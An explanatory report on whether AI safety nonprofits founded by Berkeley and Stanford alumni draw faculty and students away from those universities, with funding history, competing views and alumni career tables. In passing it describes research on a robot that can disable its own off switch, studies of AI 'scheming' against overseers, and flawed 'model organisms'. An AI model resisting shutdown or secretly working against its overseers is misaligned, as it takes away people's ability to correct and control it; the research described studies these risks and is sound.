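# Do AI safety spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford of faculty and students?

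## The universities, the spinouts and what would count as a drain

AI safety is research on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, aligned with human intentions and open to inspection. Many of its researchers trained at the University of California, Berkeley, or Stanford University, both in the San Francisco Bay Area. Over the past decade, people who studied or taught there have founded several safety organizations off campus, and other safety-minded graduates have joined large AI companies instead of becoming professors. The worry is that this leaves too few people to train new researchers, because these organizations and companies do not award doctorates.

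Here a *spinout* is a safety organization whose founders studied or taught at Berkeley or Stanford, whether or not the university has any legal tie to it. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, and does not count as a spinout. A *drain* is a loss of faculty or students that the university does not replace and that would not have happened without the spinouts.

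### How a research group trains people

A doctoral student in computer science joins the research group of one professor, who funds and directs the student's work and eventually judges the thesis. According to the *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) from UC Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, students generally spend two semesters exploring before declaring a permanent faculty advisor. Those who don't find one cannot continue in the program.

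First-year computer science PhD students at Stanford work with up to three professors, one each quarter, and must choose a permanent advisor by the middle of spring, according to the department's *PhD Frequently Asked Questions*. They must also attend two thirds of a seminar series in which professors present their research for 40 minutes each, so professors who are on campus and give talks have a better chance of attracting students. Students approach professors, who make offers only if they have a free place.

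Money limits the number of places too. During the trial quarters, the host professor and the department split the cost of the student's research job evenly. After that, according to Stanford Computer Science's *PhD Advising Guide*, the department expects the advisor to make sure the student is funded for as long as the student makes reasonable progress. Even if the student has a National Science Foundation fellowship, the advisor tops it up to the department's rate. Berkeley promises its doctoral students full support throughout, typically through a research appointment after the first year, but has only limited funds for students whose advisor temporarily runs short.

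Berkeley's computer science division has over 50 professors and about 225 graduate students, and electrical engineering has about 70 professors and 350 students. That is four or five students per professor, although group sizes vary a lot and the counts may include master's students. If a doctorate takes about five years, a group of five takes in about one new student a year. A professor's departure therefore removes perhaps one new doctoral place a year in that professor's subject, along with the courses the professor taught. This loss is small for a department of 120 professors, which may well give the place to another subject, such as databases, but it is large for a subject with only a handful of professors.

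A researcher at a nonprofit can do part of this job from outside the university. Berkeley allows an "off-campus person of sufficient distinction" to advise a doctoral student by special request, if a member of its faculty senate co-advises. Stanford students who choose an advisor outside computer science likewise need a co-advisor inside it. A spinout can pay researchers, share its compute (the specialized chips and machine time needed for AI research) and write papers with students, but the students still need an advisor or co-advisor with a university post.

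### CHAI and the other groups

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, launched Berkeley's best-known safety group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), in August 2016. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) described the center's focus as value alignment, which means training AI systems and robots to understand what a person really wants instead of relying only on their initial programming.

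Most of the founding money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a program on risks from advanced AI. Its *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. That covered only part of what Russell thought the center could spend, which was $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later around $7 million a year. His other funds were about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of that already had a use or soon would, and Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantially more. Open Philanthropy saw a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of Open Philanthropy's technical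 advisors.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, wanted to build the field of AI safety. It expected a center at a major university to make the subject easier to learn about, draw more researchers into it and secure its place within mainstream machine learning. It set no target for how many of those researchers should become professors. By that standard, a CHAI student who founds a safety nonprofit is a success, though a department that had hoped the student would take a faculty post somewhere might reasonably disagree.

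Besides Russell, the grant named three Berkeley professors (the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths) and four more at Cornell and Michigan. It named nobody at Stanford. Research started quickly. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates one of the center's first papers, *The Off-Switch Game*, to November 2016 and its first annual workshop to May 2017. In the paper, the doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell and professors Dragan, Abbeel and Russell analyzed a robot that can disable its own off switch. They showed that the robot is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is uncertain how useful the various outcomes would be.

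Safety research at Berkeley extends beyond CHAI's core faculty. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* lists Jacob Steinhardt, whose group works on making machine learning reliable and aligned with human values, and Dawn Song, who works on security, as affiliates. At Stanford, the relevant ties are through individual professors. Percy Liang supervised Steinhardt's doctorate there, and Dorsa Sadigh, who took her own doctorate at Berkeley in 2017, became a Stanford professor working on safe interaction between people and robots. Steinhardt and Sadigh in effect swapped universities, which is a reason to use the word "loss" carefully, since a graduate who leaves one of the two may join the faculty of the other.

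### The spinouts

Five organizations have a founder with a confirmed tie to Berkeley or Stanford.

| Spinout | Founder | University tie | Year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Andrew Critch (helped launch it) | Berkeley PhD in mathematics | By 2018 | Practical support for safety work, including staff for CHAI |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Paul Christiano | Berkeley PhD in computer science | 2021 | Theoretical research on explaining how neural networks behave |
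| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | Dan Hendrycks | Berkeley PhD under Steinhardt and Song | 2022 | Safety research, training courses and public advocacy |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave (co-founder) | Berkeley PhD under Russell | 2022 | Safety research, testing of AI models and events for researchers |
| Transluce | Jacob Steinhardt (co-founder) | Stanford PhD under Liang; Berkeley professor | 2024 | Open tools for understanding AI systems |

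Gleave and Hendrycks went more or less straight from their doctorates to founding their organizations. Gleave dates his degree to 2022, and FAR.AI began work that July. Hendrycks founded CAIS after finishing his, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. Paul Christiano, by his own account, earned a Berkeley doctorate in statistical learning theory and then ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI before he founded ARC, which EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* dates to 2021. ARC can hardly have drawn him away from a university career, because he founded it only after working at OpenAI.

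Critch moved partly in the other direction. He was on leave from another nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, when he helped launch CHAI and BERI, and in March 2018 he joined CHAI as its first research scientist. Calling BERI a drain would be odd, since it employs Russell's assistant at CHAI.

Of the five, then, only Steinhardt was a serving professor when the spinout began. The Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD* lists him as both chief executive of Transluce and associate professor at Berkeley.

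FAR.AI works outside the university because it picks research programs that are too large for individual academics but do not suit the interests of for-profit companies, according to *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023). By then it had 12 full-time staff, five of them technical, and had built its own computing cluster. A professor with five students who each need their own thesis would struggle to run a project that way. FAR.AI has since moved closer to application, and *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* emphasizes getting safety methods into real use.

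Spinouts can also produce their own spinouts. METR, which evaluates AI models, began as an ARC project called ARC Evals, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. The table omits METR because its link to Berkeley is through ARC rather than through a founder with a confirmed tie to the university.

### Why frontier labs count separately

Frontier labs recruit from the same research groups as the spinouts. CHAI's list of former doctoral students includes people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as the founders of CAIS and FAR.AI. A single total for everyone who "left for AI safety" would combine these groups and suggest the wrong remedy. If a student of Russell's joins Google DeepMind, closing every safety nonprofit in California would not bring that student back to a university, and it might even send a few more people to the companies.

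The two kinds of employer also have different purposes. In the letter that launched Transluce, its founders argued that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because commercial priorities create a conflict of interest. On that view, a nonprofit does some of the independent checking that people might otherwise expect from universities, and a researcher who moves to one has not joined industry.

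The line is less clear than this suggests. Christiano and Steinhardt both worked at OpenAI before founding their own organizations. While running CAIS, Hendrycks became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI for $1 a year and no equity. FAR.AI does paid consulting for companies that build frontier models, under independence rules it describes in *We are committed to transparency*. Still, a person's main employer is usually on record, which is enough for counting.

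### Three flows

Graduates who do not become professors, such as Gleave and Hendrycks, are the most visible group. Universities expect students to leave after their doctorates, so Berkeley loses nothing at that point, whether they go to a nonprofit or to a faculty post at Princeton. Any loss comes later, when a university advertises a professorship in AI safety and gets fewer good applicants. That university may not be the one that trained the missing candidate. The loss could be large over a career. A professor who takes one new student a year for thirty years trains about thirty people, some of whom become professors in turn. Liang trained Steinhardt, and Steinhardt helped to train Hendrycks, all within about a decade. If somebody equally good takes the professorship instead, most of those thirty still get their training.

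When a sitting professor leaves, four or five students and the professor's courses immediately need new arrangements. Partial departures are harder to assess. A professor on leave, often for up to two years, keeps the university post while working elsewhere, and one with a double post like Steinhardt's splits their time between two employers. In both cases the faculty list stays the same, although students may see less of their advisor.

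Some would-be students skip the doctorate and go straight to a job. Universities have no record of them because they never apply. Gleave, who runs one of the organizations that might hire such people, seems to think too many take this route. In March 2024 he published an essay titled *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. Both universities presumably fill an empty place with another applicant, so any damage would lie more in who applies and what they want to study than in the number of students. Other people work and study at the same time. Lawrence Chan, a student of Dragan and Russell, went to work at METR in January 2023 while still pursuing his Berkeley doctorate.

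### What a drain would have to show

The claim that the spinouts drain Berkeley and Stanford combines five separate claims. This report first covers the main views of the departures, then the five claims in roughly this order.

1. People leave, or never come, in numbers that matter. A few famous founders do not establish this. In 2023 FAR.AI had 12 full-time staff and CAIS somewhat more than a dozen, and some of FAR.AI's technical staff had come from firms such as Microsoft and the trading company Jane Street.
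2. The universities do not replace them. What counts is the number of safety faculty over time, meaning professors who supervise doctoral students on making AI systems reliable, aligned with human intentions or open to inspection. A university can lose one such professor, hire two and be better off than before.
3. The leavers would otherwise have stayed in university research. This is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the spinout, and nobody can observe it directly. Job offers are some evidence. Critch, for one, has had offers of university faculty posts, so an academic career was a real option for him. For a graduate whose other offer came from OpenAI, the nonprofit took nothing from a university.
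4. The spinouts are the cause. Company salaries, company compute or a shortage of university money could empty a department just as well. If one of those is responsible, the drain may be real, but shutting down the nonprofits would not cure it.
5. Students end up worse off. They might have fewer advisors to choose from, fewer courses or less of their advisor's time. Against that one has to set whatever the spinouts give back, such as joint research with university groups, and a student could come out ahead even in a department that has lost a professor.

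## Four views of the departures

Observers draw four conclusions from the departures. On the *drain* view, the universities are losing the people who train researchers and keep knowledge of AI public. On the *overflow* view, the spinouts mostly hire people for whom the universities had no room. On the *refuge* view, frontier labs cause the harm to universities, and the nonprofits keep some researchers in open, public-interest work close to campus. On the *urgency* view, leaving is right even if it harms the universities, because the work is too urgent to delay.

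The drain and urgency views have defenders in print. Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for the overflow or refuge view, so both are reconstructed here from partial arguments published by various people.

### The drain view

In July 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that AI labs were hiring away professors of computer science, economics and even philosophy. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley, and Jennifer Chayes, the dean of its computing college, were worried. Zhang Yaqi's Chinese-language summary of the reporting, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, includes both of their arguments.

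Gonzalez's argument rests on a cycle in which professors leave for industry and come back. It goes roughly like this:

1. Professors who work in industry for a while pick up technical experience and insights of their own.
2. When they return, they pass these on to their students, so the university gains from having let them go.
3. Most of the colleagues who have used academic leave to join AI labs will stay there, because the labs have research resources that universities can't match.
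4. The university therefore loses the professors, and its students lose what those professors would have brought back.

He supports the third step by imagining himself in their place. If he had the labs' resources, he would find it very hard to give them up and go back to research with graduate students who have hardly any equipment. He also thinks departures rose sharply in 2026 and that the knock-on effects are worse than most people realize.

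On this view, the number of people who return matters more than the number who leave. If eight of ten professors on leave come back, the university has lost two and has eight who know how the labs currently work. If only two come back, it has to replace eight and has gained little.

Some evidence supports Gonzalez's view. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), describes a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that tracked about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States. About 70% of those who moved to companies were still at companies five years later. Many of them presumably resigned outright or never held a professorship, so they differ from the professors on leave Gonzalez has in mind, who have posts waiting for them.

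Part-time posts could in principle keep the cycle going without anyone having to come back, but Stanford seems to dislike them. Parekh's *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers* quotes Stefano Ermon, an associate professor there, as saying that the university wants people "100% committed to academia". Such a policy protects students from advisors who are only partly available, but it may also lead some faculty who would have stayed part-time to leave entirely.

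Chayes worries about the West's position in open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and build on. She argues that if the best people keep moving to companies that build closed models, the West will become less able to compete with the strong Chinese open-source models. Academics contribute to open-source AI even if they never release a model, because their papers help other people train and deploy models more efficiently and safely.

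The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* makes a similar case about software. The Berkeley labs that produced Spark and Ray, two widely used open-source tools for large computations, worked to five-year horizons. AI researchers now leave for industry before their projects mature, and their later work belongs to their employers. The foundation cites a study by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin that counted 211 AI faculty who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, 149 for industry jobs and 62 to found startups. That is about 14 a year across the continent, and the count ends well before the current boom, so it mainly shows that the problem is old. Professors may also take students along. When Geoffrey Hinton sold a startup from his Toronto lab to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students went with him, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and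 money is all you need*.

Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas are more concerned with who will be able to govern AI. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), which they published on the legal site Lawfare, starts from the premise that knowledge of AI is power. The people who know the most work at the labs, where they use models months ahead of those available to the public. According to figures Chandar and Frazier cite, AI agents working for the median researcher at OpenAI do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. As professors and students join the labs, expertise collects in what the two call the "Silicon Tower", and society risks losing the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build.

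If only lab employees understand the newest systems, though, a professor who stays at Stanford doesn't understand them either. Staying helps if outsiders can learn enough from released models, or if the labs give them early access. Even so, a government that wants independent advice still needs to find someone without a stake in the company.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also care about independence. In *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), first published in *Nature*, they argue that the outflow threatens independent critique, ethical scrutiny, and research driven by curiosity instead of profit. They cite a model of nearly seven million papers in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The ratio compares two extreme groups, and if average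 veterans almost never move, 100 times their rate could still be modest. But it suggests that universities lose people early, before most of their supervising years.

The worry has spread beyond computer science. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, said she worried about losing faculty to AI, The News International reported in *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* describes companies raiding departments of philosophy, economics and public policy.

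Gonzalez, Chayes, Chandar and Frazier all discuss frontier labs, and none of them accuses a safety nonprofit of draining anything. Their arguments count against the spinouts only if losing a professor to a nonprofit is about as bad as losing one to Meta. This is plausible for supervision, since neither employer awards doctorates, and Gonzalez's cycle breaks in the same way if the professor never returns. Chayes's argument applies much less well to nonprofits. Transluce, the nonprofit Jacob Steinhardt co-founded, builds open tools, so a researcher who moves there from Berkeley still adds to what everyone can use. Chandar and Frazier might even welcome such a move, if the nonprofit has the expertise to check the labs and is free to speak about what it finds.

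### The overflow view

Many academics aren't alarmed. Sternlicht (2025) interviewed engineering professors and department chairs in June 2025 for the Fortune article *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs*, and they were divided. Some thought that company offers were depleting the departments that train the next generation of doctoral students, with no public benefit in return. Others saw academia as a thriving part of a booming labor market. The interviewees came from Johns Hopkins, Chicago, Northwestern and New York University, not Berkeley or Stanford, and none had left academia for a company.

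Some of what they described supports both camps. Henry Hoffman, who chairs computer science at Chicago, lost a star doctoral student to a "high six-figure" offer from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Yet applications to his doctoral program had risen about 12% in a few years, and he was under pressure to hire more professors to teach the extra students. Larry Birnbaum at Northwestern was trying to recruit a promising PhD when Google invited the same person to meet its cofounder and its chief executive. But at Johns Hopkins, "hundreds" of people had applied for professorships at a new data science and AI institute.

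According to the overflow view, spinouts employ people and run projects that universities cannot accommodate. There are too few professorships and doctoral places for everyone who wants to do safety research, and some of the research needs more compute and more engineers than a professor can assemble. Closing a spinout would therefore eliminate jobs without returning anyone to campus.

The first premise is well supported, at least for beginners. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a program that pairs early-career safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. "Academia is not hurting for students," Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher then about to become a professor at Boston University, told Transformer. Zucker's *AI Talent Frenzy Complicates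 How Universities Retain, Recruit Doctoral Students* reports that prospective doctoral students had already sent her a great many emails months before the deadline. But Zucker adds that the fear of missing out has reached campus and could weaken doctoral education.

The second premise comes from Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI after his Berkeley doctorate. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips and a team of expensive engineers, and he told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". FAR.AI chose its projects to fill that gap. The notes to Pour's 2023 podcast interview with him, *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*, list a shared compute cluster for safety researchers among his ideas for what else the field could use.

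The last step, that the spinouts add jobs instead of moving them, doesn't follow from the rest, and nobody seems to have argued for it in print. A project may be impossible at Berkeley even though the person running it could have been a professor there, working on something smaller. The large number of applicants doesn't support that step either, because most of them are early in their careers and could not supervise anyone. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as possible with limited money and time), grants that the main bottleneck may be a lack of experienced researchers who can mentor others. If so, there could be far too many would-be students and too few advisors at the same time. A spinout that hired an experienced researcher from a university would then worsen that university's shortage of advisors, though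 the spinout might also mentor a dozen people itself.

### The refuge view

The refuge view accepts much of what Gonzalez and Chayes say about companies and gives the nonprofits a different role. It can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier labs would attract safety researchers with pay, compute and access to models whether or not any nonprofit existed.
2. Once inside, those researchers publish less freely, because their employer decides what may come out.
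3. A nonprofit can offer something like a lab's pace with something like a university's freedom.
4. Some people who would otherwise work at a lab therefore choose a nonprofit, where they can still publish, work with university groups and co-advise students.
5. So the nonprofits reduce the universities' loss, and closing them would increase it.

Transformer supports the second and third premises. Around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they restricted what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for unflattering implications, and said this affected which projects people were willing to start. According to the article, researchers who want to avoid both corporate constraints and the burdens of academia often choose nonprofits as a "third path". Although Transformer's main funder, Coefficient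 Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also pays for much of the nonprofit safety field, the article is critical of that field.

As for the fourth premise, several people have moved from labs to nonprofits. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs ARC. Christiano, who ran ARC before him, had also worked at OpenAI. The founder and several researchers of METR, which evaluates models, also came from frontier labs. These researchers joined organizations that can publish, but they did not return to professorships.

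Schneier and Sanders come close to this view when they advise both universities and "mission-driven labs" to offer people a public mission and intellectual freedom instead of competing on pay. Researchers do seem to value this freedom. According to studies that Schneier and Sanders cite, industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries roughly 20% below those of comparable jobs that forbid it. In *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, Bratton describes how Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also wants to slow the flow from academia to Big Tech, by encouraging academics to publish more open research. But neither Konwinski nor Schneier and Sanders claim that safety nonprofits keep people near a campus who would otherwise be at a lab.

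The argument depends mostly on that claim. A nonprofit is a refuge if its staff would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, but a drain if they would have become professors, no matter how openly it publishes. Both can be true of the same nonprofit, since different employees might have taken different jobs.

It is also unclear how much this openness helps a university. Many safety researchers post their findings first, or only, on LessWrong, a community forum. Some language-processing academics complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, don't engage with mainstream academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. A Berkeley student can read a LessWrong post for free, but a group that doesn't follow the academic literature is a less useful collaborator than its closeness to campus suggests. Transformer attributes both groupthink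 and fast collaboration to the close ties among Bay Area organizations, where colleagues, friends and partners often work at the nonprofits and the labs.

### The urgency view

Defenders of the urgency view can accept everything Gonzalez says and still think people should leave. They believe AI may soon become powerful enough to do enormous harm if nobody has worked out how to control it. They also think universities reward the wrong work and are too slow. They conclude that a researcher who can do more good elsewhere should go, even if a department loses an advisor.

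The strength of this argument depends heavily on how soon one expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2032. Somebody who expects AGI in 2029 will see little point in becoming a professor to train that student, though the student would publish some research along the way. Somebody who expects it in 2045 has good reason to, because by then the student could have trained several others. Hilton told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel that "we can't be standing around writing", though he did not say that he felt this way himself. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* wrote that academia "might solve alignment in 100 years, but we need it in 10".

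Slow publication is a weaker reason to leave than it sounds, because professors put their papers online before review, as everybody else in machine learning does. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, complained to Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. But Gleave told the same site that people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter by the time of the conference.

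The same commenter's complaint about incentives is more serious. Academics need publications, the commenter argued, so they study what they can test on current systems and choose quick subproblems instead of trying to understand the core difficulties. Nonprofits have their own incentives, such as pleasing a small group of donors, but a founder can at least spend three years on one hard problem without having to satisfy a thesis committee or meet a tenure deadline.

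Access is the other reason. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists kinds of research that benefit greatly from a lab's unreleased models and infrastructure:

- testing whether a model's abilities have reached the danger levels in a company's safety policy
- building "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately created flaw, to try out safety techniques on them
- finding ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are

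Anca Dragan, a Berkeley professor named in CHAI's founding grant, seems to have reasoned this way. When she joined Google DeepMind, she said she needed data, compute and a budget for frontier safety research, according to ifanr. Her move fits both the drain view and the urgency view.

Access can be overrated, though. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the best models, but some lab employees report having little more access than academics do. Researchers who do leave for access have more reason to join a lab than a nonprofit, because nonprofits also have to ask the labs for it. Some people who are just as worried about AI refuse to join a lab because the labs mainly build more capable AI, and better safety research there might not make up for that. For them, urgency is a reason to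 join a nonprofit or stay at a university.

### Does safety research suit universities?

The usual reply to the urgency view is that at least some safety problems suit academia well. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues this at length. Its author admits that universities are bureaucratic, slow and obsessed with credentials, but thinks that having to publish forces people to turn vague worries into concrete problems and solutions. Universities also offer mentoring, and the public relies on them to tell knowledge from quackery. The author wanted most AI safety research to be academic, with independent research as the exception.

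One commenter in the replies kept a wish list of safety projects, some clearly well suited to academia and others "a terrible fit", and thought each person should consider the project and their own position before choosing where to work. A tenured professor is well placed to work on safety at a university, but somebody without the right credentials is not. The author agreed, though with a different emphasis. The commenter expected most people to be more productive at a nonprofit than as a graduate student or professor, while the author wanted to promote academic careers over independent research. Another commenter expected graduate students to get better mentoring at a university, though mostly while working on irrelevant problems.

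The commenter with the wish list pointed to mechanistic interpretability, where much of the progress had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI and Anthropic. The commenter who had praised university mentoring answered that SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's individual predictions, came from universities. The essay's author counted value learning, CHAI's specialty, among the subjects that suit academia. Both sides can be right, because looking inside a very large model takes the model and a lot of compute, whereas the first papers on value learning needed mathematics and a few small experiments. But these examples predate the newest systems, and value learning on a frontier model might now need a lab's resources too.

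The defender of SHAP and LIME also proposed that the safety community define problems and academics solve them. ImageNet, a public test of image recognition, had similarly given researchers a clear goal, which a university team then met with a neural network called AlexNet. A skeptic elsewhere in the discussion thought that stating the right problem may be the hardest part in such a young field. Under the proposed arrangement, a spinout that published good test problems would give universities something to work on, which might make up for their loss of its founder.

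One commenter doubted that endowing a professorship in AGI safety at Berkeley would help, because the university might use the money for research it would have done anyway and add the words "AGI safety" to its press releases. The commenter thought it much better to fund a particular project under Steinhardt or Stuart Russell, since a donor could compare it with projects elsewhere. Losing such a professor therefore matters even if the post remains, because the university may fill it with somebody excellent who works on something else.

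Researchers who leave academia also leave behind checks such as peer review. Transformer cites a group of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its overseers, are repeating the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, when scientists who badly wanted to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. A small community whose members share a worry is prone to the same error, and review by strangers is one protection against it. That protection is imperfect, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Still, a safety result that only friends have checked will have trouble convincing a regulator, which matters more when the danger is more urgent.

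### What each view predicts

The views overlap, and evidence on a single question won't show which is right. A shrinking safety faculty would fit every view except the overflow view. The others differ mostly over what the leavers would have done otherwise. The drain view requires that they would have stayed in academia, and the refuge view that they would have gone to a frontier lab. The urgency view predicts the least because it is mainly a judgment about what matters. Proof of a drain would not refute it, but evidence that university groups do equally valuable safety work would weaken it considerably.

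The table applies the drain view to the spinouts, which goes further than Gonzalez and the others do.

| Question | Drain | Overflow | Refuge | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do safety graduates go? | Spinouts take many who could have been professors | Spinouts take people without academic posts, and professorships still fill | Most leavers go to frontier labs, fewer to nonprofits | Many of the best go wherever they can work fastest |
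| Has the safety faculty shrunk? | Yes, and few on leave return | No, it is steady or growing | If so, because of frontier labs | Perhaps, but leaving can still be right |
| Would the leavers otherwise have become professors? | Many would | Few would | Few would; most would be at frontier labs | Some would, and would have done less good |
| What do students lose? | Advisors, courses and knowledge from industry | Little, and they gain places to work | Advisors, mainly to frontier labs | Some supervision, which matters less if time is short |
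| What do the spinouts give back? | Too little to make up for the loss | Compute and projects too large for a professor | Open research and help with supervision | Faster safety research, whether or not universities benefit |

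## Where safety doctoral graduates have gone

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley probably has the most complete public list of safety graduates from either university. In September 2026 the list included 15 former doctoral students. Three are professors, five work at safety nonprofits, five at frontier labs and two at other firms.

| Left CHAI | Former student | Latest post on CHAI's page | Kind of employer |
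|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Dorsa Sadigh | Professor, Stanford | University |
| 2018 | Jaime Fernández Fisac | Professor, Princeton | University |
| 2020 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Professor, MIT | University |
| 2020 | Rohin Shah | Google DeepMind | Frontier lab |
| 2020 | Thanard Kurutach | Cruise | Other firm |
| 2021 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Hortus AI | Other firm |
| 2021 | Vael Gates | FAR.AI | Safety nonprofit |
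| 2022 | Dan Hendrycks | CAIS | Safety nonprofit |
| 2022 | Smitha Milli | Meta | Frontier lab |
| 2023 | Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | Safety nonprofit |
| 2023 | Lawrence Chan | METR | Safety nonprofit |
| 2023 | Michael Dennis | Google DeepMind | Frontier lab |
| 2024 | Olivia Watkins | OpenAI | Frontier lab |
| 2024 | Sam Toyer | OpenAI | Frontier lab |
| No date | Daniel Filan | MATS | Safety nonprofit |

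Three of the five nonprofit posts are at spinouts, or four counting Chan's at METR, which has only an indirect link, through ARC. Gleave and Hendrycks work at the spinouts they founded, and Gates joined FAR.AI as head of community. Filan manages research at MATS, the mentoring program, which is not a spinout. Only Gates and perhaps Chan took a job at a spinout that somebody else had started. Heavy recruiting among Russell's students would probably have produced more such hires.

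Most of the five graduates at frontier labs still work on safety. Shah is on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team and Toyer is on OpenAI's model safety team, while Milli, at Meta, studies how systems such as Twitter's ranking algorithm affect the people who use them. The universities have lost possible supervisors, but that isn't necessarily a loss to safety research.

### How much the list can show

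Seven of the 15 graduates left by 2021, and three of those became professors. Another seven left from 2022 on, and none became professors. Three of them work at nonprofits and four at frontier labs. The remaining entry, Filan's, has no date. This doesn't necessarily mean that safety graduates stopped wanting professorships around 2022, when the spinouts were getting started.

That may be true, but seven graduates in each group is very little evidence. If the leaving date made no difference, all three professors would still fall in the earlier group by chance about one time in ten. And if one graduate in five becomes a professor, a group of seven would include no professors about a fifth of the time.

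The earlier group has also had longer to find a faculty post. Fisac left in 2018, by CHAI's dates, and worked at the self-driving car company Waymo before becoming a professor. According to a CHAI notice, he started at Princeton in the summer of 2020, and Hadfield-Menell was to start at MIT in July 2021, the year after Hadfield-Menell left. On Fisac's schedule, someone who left in 2024 would not have become a professor until 2026.

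CHAI's page is out of date. It still lists Sadigh and Hadfield-Menell as assistant professors and says that Hadfield-Menell will start at MIT in 2021. Current university pages confirm two of the three professorships, but with newer ranks. Stanford's *Dorsa Sadigh* lists her as an associate professor, on partial leave until May 2027, and Hadfield-Menell describes himself as an associate professor at MIT on his homepage, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. For the other 13, CHAI's page is the only evidence of their present jobs, and some of them may well have moved. The notice about Fisac shows that he took the Princeton job, but it doesn't show that he still has it.

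The term "graduate" is slightly loose here, since Chan joined METR before finishing his doctorate and Filan's entry still lists him as a PhD student.

### People the list leaves out

At least three recent graduates are missing from CHAI's alumni section. Scott Emmons, who earned his doctorate under Russell, is listed among the center's affiliates as a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The center still lists Hanlin Zhu and Niklas Lauffer as students, but the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab included both in its June 2026 profile of its graduating class (BAIR, 2026). Zhu was going to OpenAI and Lauffer to Google DeepMind.

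Adding these three people gives 18: three professors, five at safety nonprofits, eight at frontier labs and two at other firms. Emmons's entry has no leaving date, but he was still working with interns at CHAI in about 2024, so he belongs with the later group, which then has ten members and still no professor. The probability that all three professors would fall among the earlier seven by chance drops to about one in twenty. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the three additions are the people whose new jobs were easy to find.

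Other graduates are probably missing too. CHAI's list of current doctoral students includes seven who started in 2019 or 2020, and most of them would normally have finished by late 2026. If two of the seven were now assistant professors, the contrast between earlier and later graduates would look much weaker.

A list of doctoral students also leaves out people who came to Berkeley for a postdoc, a temporary research job that many people take between a doctorate and a professorship. CHAI's alumni include two former postdocs who became professors, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State University and Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California. Both took their doctorates elsewhere, Mohan at UCLA and Bıyık at Stanford. A third former research fellow, Alex Turner, went to Google DeepMind. Two out of three is a much higher rate than among the doctoral students, as one would expect, since people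 who take a postdoc have usually decided to try for an academic career. Counting Mohan and Bıyık raises the number of professors CHAI has helped to produce from three to at least five. Bıyık arrived after the spinouts had begun to appear, and was a postdoc at CHAI in 2022 and 2023.

### The rest of Berkeley's class of 2026

The paths of Russell's two students are easier to interpret alongside those of their classmates. In 2026, BAIR profiled 37 people in robotics, computer vision, language models and other fields. Many were still looking for work, and 22 named a fairly definite next step. Of those, 17 were going to companies and five to universities.

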